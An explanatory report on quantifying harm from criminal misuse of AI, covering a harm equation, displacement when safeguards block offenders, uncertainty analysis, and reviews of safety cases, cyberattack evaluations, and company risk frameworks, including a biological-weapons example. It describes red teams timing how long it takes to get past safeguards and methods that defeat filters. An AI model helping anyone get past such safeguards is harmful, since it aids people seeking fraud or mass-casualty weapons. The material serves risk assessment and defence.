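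Capability tests do not measure the attempt rate. For the same test score, novices' attempts could stay level, double or rise fivefold. Situational crime prevention is most useful for this factor, because the attempt rate depends on how much effort, risk and reward people see in the crime. Evidence from other crimes suggests that an easier crime will attract more attempts, especially from casual offenders, but it doesn't provide a reliable figure for AI-assisted fraud.

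The other factors can change too. If every scammer sends more messages, potential victims may grow suspicious and the success rate may fall. An expert scammer who no longer spends time answering replies may target richer victims, which would raise the harm per success.

### Adding safeguards

The number of offences a safeguard prevents depends on what the blocked offenders do next:

net offences prevented = blocked × (1 − displacement share × relative harm of the substitute)

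The relative harm is the expected harm from a displaced attempt divided by the expected harm from the original attempt, where expected harm accounts for the chance of success. A displaced attempt with half the expected harm therefore counts as half of an original offence.

| Offences blocked | Displacement share | Relative harm | Net offences prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 800 |
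| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | −200 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.83 | 20 |

The safeguard in the second row increases harm because most offenders switch to something more harmful. This can happen whenever the displacement share multiplied by the relative harm is more than 1. The last row shows the gang that defrauds 120 people with a chatbot and 100 without one, which gives a relative harm of 0.83.

Counting refused requests can overstate how many offences a provider has blocked. If 100 people each get ten refusals and then give up, the provider has recorded 1,000 refusals but blocked at most 100 offences. If each of them gets an answer on the eleventh try, the provider has blocked no offences.

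The formula also leaves out the burden on legitimate users and any diffusion of benefits. Analysts have to avoid counting the safeguard twice. If they have already lowered the success rate in the harm equation to account for a filter, they shouldn't also subtract the offences the filter blocked.

### Where the numbers could come from

No single source covers all the inputs, and those for the attempt rate are among the weakest.

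| Input | Possible sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People interested | Forum membership, search traffic | Many are only curious, and organised groups stay off public forums |
| Share who attempt | Providers' account records, customer lists seized from criminal services | Private models leave no records |
| Success rate | Uplift trials, tests of each step in a crime script | Volunteers and harmless tasks stand in for real ones |
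| Harm per success | Victim surveys, bank and insurance records | A few very large losses can dominate the average |
| Displacement share | Staggered introduction of safeguards, shared ban data | Researchers can't look everywhere offenders might go |
| Relative harm | Losses compared by method of attack | Records rarely describe the method |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers mostly publicise their successes and that targets can report only the attacks they detect. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of failed attacks, which usually goes unrecorded.

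Total losses can still serve as a check. In the fraud example, the estimated harm without AI is £850,000. If bank records for the years before the model's release show losses of £2 million, at least one of the factors is too low. The records don't show which, but they rule out many combinations of values that would otherwise look reasonable.

Uplift trials take months, while new models appear every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from a model's scores on public benchmarks, so that researchers would need new trials only for spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. However, there are few trials to fit such a regression to. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they give a fivefold uplift as an example. A trial planned around that figure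 could easily miss the tripling of novices' success in the fraud example.

### Showing the uncertainty

Multiplying four best guesses gives a single figure that looks more certain than it is. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each factor lies between a third of the best guess and three times the best guess, and that each guess is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for total harm runs from a ninth of the product to nine times the product. The expected harm is about 2.4 times the product, because the true harm can exceed the product by many more pounds than it can fall short.

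When the ranges are less tidy, analysts can use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Errors in the estimates often aren't independent, since someone who overrates AI will probably guess too high for both the attempt rate and the success rate. Murray and colleagues deal with this by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

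Varying one factor at a time shows which data would be most useful to collect. In the fraud example, the novices add £100,000 if their number of attempts stays the same, £250,000 if it doubles and £700,000 if it rises fivefold. A survey of people who had considered committing the fraud might narrow that range, but another capability test would not.

### Four existing methods

#### A safety case for safeguards

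A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work.

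Their model treats friction as time. The developer pays a "red team" to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. A separate team tests how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the total. Experts estimate how much time novices would be willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. The harm in a year is then:

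harm = number of attempts × harm per success × average success rate, given the time people spend

The table shows this method applied to invented figures for 100 attempts a year, on the assumption that evading the safeguards makes all work with the assistant take three times as long.

| Time spent before giving up | Attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with it, no safeguards | Success with it and safeguards |
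|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 90 days | 30 | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 180 days | 20 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 1.3 | 13 | 4 |

The assistant would add 11.7 successes a year without safeguards and 2.7 with them. (The paper's printed formula for harm without the assistant uses the success rate with it, which appears to be a misprint.)

This is the closest of the four methods to situational crime prevention, because it estimates how much extra effort a safeguard causes and how many people would put up with it. It also covers safeguard failures. In one simulation with example figures, someone releases a way to evade every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that can restrict access within a month would act in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method wouldn't work for crimes that need only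 a few requests.

Its main weakness is that it assumes a fixed number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Choosing a high number of attempts doesn't quite achieve this. Suppose the assistant doubles the attempts in the table from 100 to 200. It then adds 6.7 successes, because 8 people succeed with it and 1.3 would have succeeded without it. A developer who assumes 200 attempts in both cases gets only 5.4, because the higher number also raises the estimate of harm without the assistant.

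#### Google DeepMind's attack chains

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) based their tests on how attacks happen. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware. They used records of past breaches and experts' estimates of cost to look for the bottlenecks in each type, then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that test the skills needed to overcome them.

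They compare this with measuring inflation. They want to track how difficult a basket of attacks is for the attacker, as statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. The measures include how long a task takes with AI, how often it succeeds, how much skill it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded on 40% of those on evading detection but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. This difference, which an overall score would have hidden, shows defenders where attackers are likely to save the most effort.

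An analyst can't infer how much crime will rise from a fall in cost alone. If an attack costs $10,000 and AI saves $3,500, the number of attacks could double or barely change, depending on how many people the cost had deterred. Rodriguez and colleagues' method is a good way to find which step AI makes cheaper, but it doesn't estimate how offenders will respond, so the analyst needs separate evidence for that.

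#### SaferAI's quantitative models

Murray and colleagues come closest to estimating every term in the harm equation. They modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step.

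To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so long that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts.

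The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 had raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. But the two benchmarks don't test persuasion, so the phishing estimate rests on what a language model inferred from scores on hacking tasks. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers, but the experts' ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline data, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

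The findings about the experts may be more useful than the figures. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. The simulated experts usually came within 6% of the human ones on probabilities but gave quantities up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Estimates of probabilities differed less partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the pattern also fits the lack of data on how many people attempt these crimes.

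The models also leave out safeguards and any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability of getting that access. This would help, but it wouldn't account for blocked attackers who switch to another AI model.

#### Company safety frameworks

The companies' own frameworks mostly describe risk in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels of capability, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains: a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize"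 the risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this leaves it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of certain dangerous models make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company also publishes risk reports that consider capabilities, possible attackers and safeguards together. Its February 2026 report rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The rating covered both the marginal risk from Anthropic's own models and the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Considering both is sensible because many small marginal risks can add up. But other developers may have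 weaker safeguards, so the absolute rating isn't an estimate of the industry's actual risk.

A verbal rating such as "very low" may mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers attach a number to each level. Ratings also depend on whether the safeguards are working. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered contractors' use of its models for eleven months. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's rating for known weapons got worse but did not rise above "low". The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely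 largely on what the company says about itself.

The table compares how the four methods treat the parts of an estimate.

| Method | Attempts | Success | Harm | Safeguards and displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Fixed | Depends on time spent | Expert estimate | Measures evasion time, ignores switching |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Not estimated | Tests of bottleneck skills | Used to choose attacks | Could measure the cost that defences add |
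| Murray and colleagues | Expert and AI estimates | Estimated step by step | Expert and AI estimates | Left out |
| Company frameworks | Discussed in words | Capability tests and some trials | Minimum level of severity | Safeguards assessed in detail, displacement only indirectly |

For ordinary fraud, analysts could find the bottleneck as Rodriguez and colleagues do, measure friction as Clymer and colleagues do, and give a range for every estimate as Murray and colleagues do. They would still have to collect their own data on attempts and displacement.

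### Rare catastrophic misuse

The approach works least well when the crime is very rare and could kill many people. Suppose 100 people in the world would consider a biological attack, 2% of them try in a given year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each successful attack kills a million people. The expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year, even though an attack would succeed only about once in 500 years. If AI raised the success rate to three in 1,000, the expected harm would rise by 4,000 deaths a year.

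Nobody could observe that change. A randomised trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to detect it reliably, but the laboratory trial of novices' virology skills had 153 participants in total. Crime statistics wouldn't show it either, because centuries could pass between attacks. The number of interested people and the attempt rate would also be little more than guesses.

#### The case for acting on capability alone

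Anthropic's February report argues for precaution. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and with limited casualties, but a pandemic can cause trillions of dollars of damage, so even a modest increase in the risk matters. There may be no early warning signs to learn from, and defences against these weapons are harder to build than defences against hacking. The report also explains that test results are hard to convert into a probability because nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill the work takes, and the tests must use harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

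In one of Anthropic's own trials, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic still gave the model stronger protections as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic science education acquire such a weapon. The harm equation could not have settled this decision, because a higher score for a plan that fails doesn't show how often a better plan would work.

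Friction is less reliable against actors with strong motives, and a fee or a few refusals won't deter a state weapons programme. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

#### What scripts and bottlenecks add

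Even a developer that acts on capability alone has to decide which capabilities matter and where to put safeguards, and crime scripts can help with both. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons partly because knowledge can speed up their development, whereas radiological and nuclear weapons depend more on materials that are hard to get. Its policy defines the danger level for new biological weapons in terms of a bottleneck, namely whether a model could replace one of the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

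The script also affects which safeguard failures are most serious. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about methods that reliably defeat its filters for that whole period. A trick that works only for an afternoon is less useful to the attacker. The company admits it isn't certain of this, because someone might get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

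*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, calls for more of this kind of analysis, with new tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm. Such tests are becoming more urgent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's danger level for new weapons, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

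Scripts can also lead an analyst to underestimate risk, because a group that can complete one step of an attack is probably better than average at the rest. If an attack has four steps and each has a 10% chance of success, multiplying those chances gives one in 10,000. But if a group that completes the first step has a 50% chance at each later step, the overall chance is one in 80. An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who have completed the ones before it, as Murray and colleagues asked their experts to do.

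#### Displacement when the substitute is less deadly

A safeguard can still prevent most of the harm from an attack when the attacker switches to another method, as a committed attacker probably will. Suppose every blocked attacker turns to explosives (a displacement share of 1), and the expected harm is one-thousandth as great (a relative harm of 0.001). The safeguard then prevents 99.9% of the expected harm from the attacks it blocks. If attackers can instead use an open-weight model that is almost as good, the relative harm is close to 1 and the safeguard prevents almost nothing. For catastrophic misuse, the quality of the best substitute therefore matters much more than how many attackers switch.

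#### Deciding without a probability

A developer can also work backwards from the cost of a safeguard to the reduction in risk that would justify it. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a filter costs legitimate users $100 million a year, it is worth having if it lowers the yearly probability of a disaster of that size by more than about one in 160,000. Experts may be able to agree on whether the true reduction is above that figure even if they can't agree on a best estimate.

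This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the imagined loss is large enough. A developer can guard against this by naming the step in the attack that the filter would block, the people it would stop, and the substitutes they would have. If the filter blocks only information that is already in textbooks, it may not achieve even a reduction of one in 160,000.
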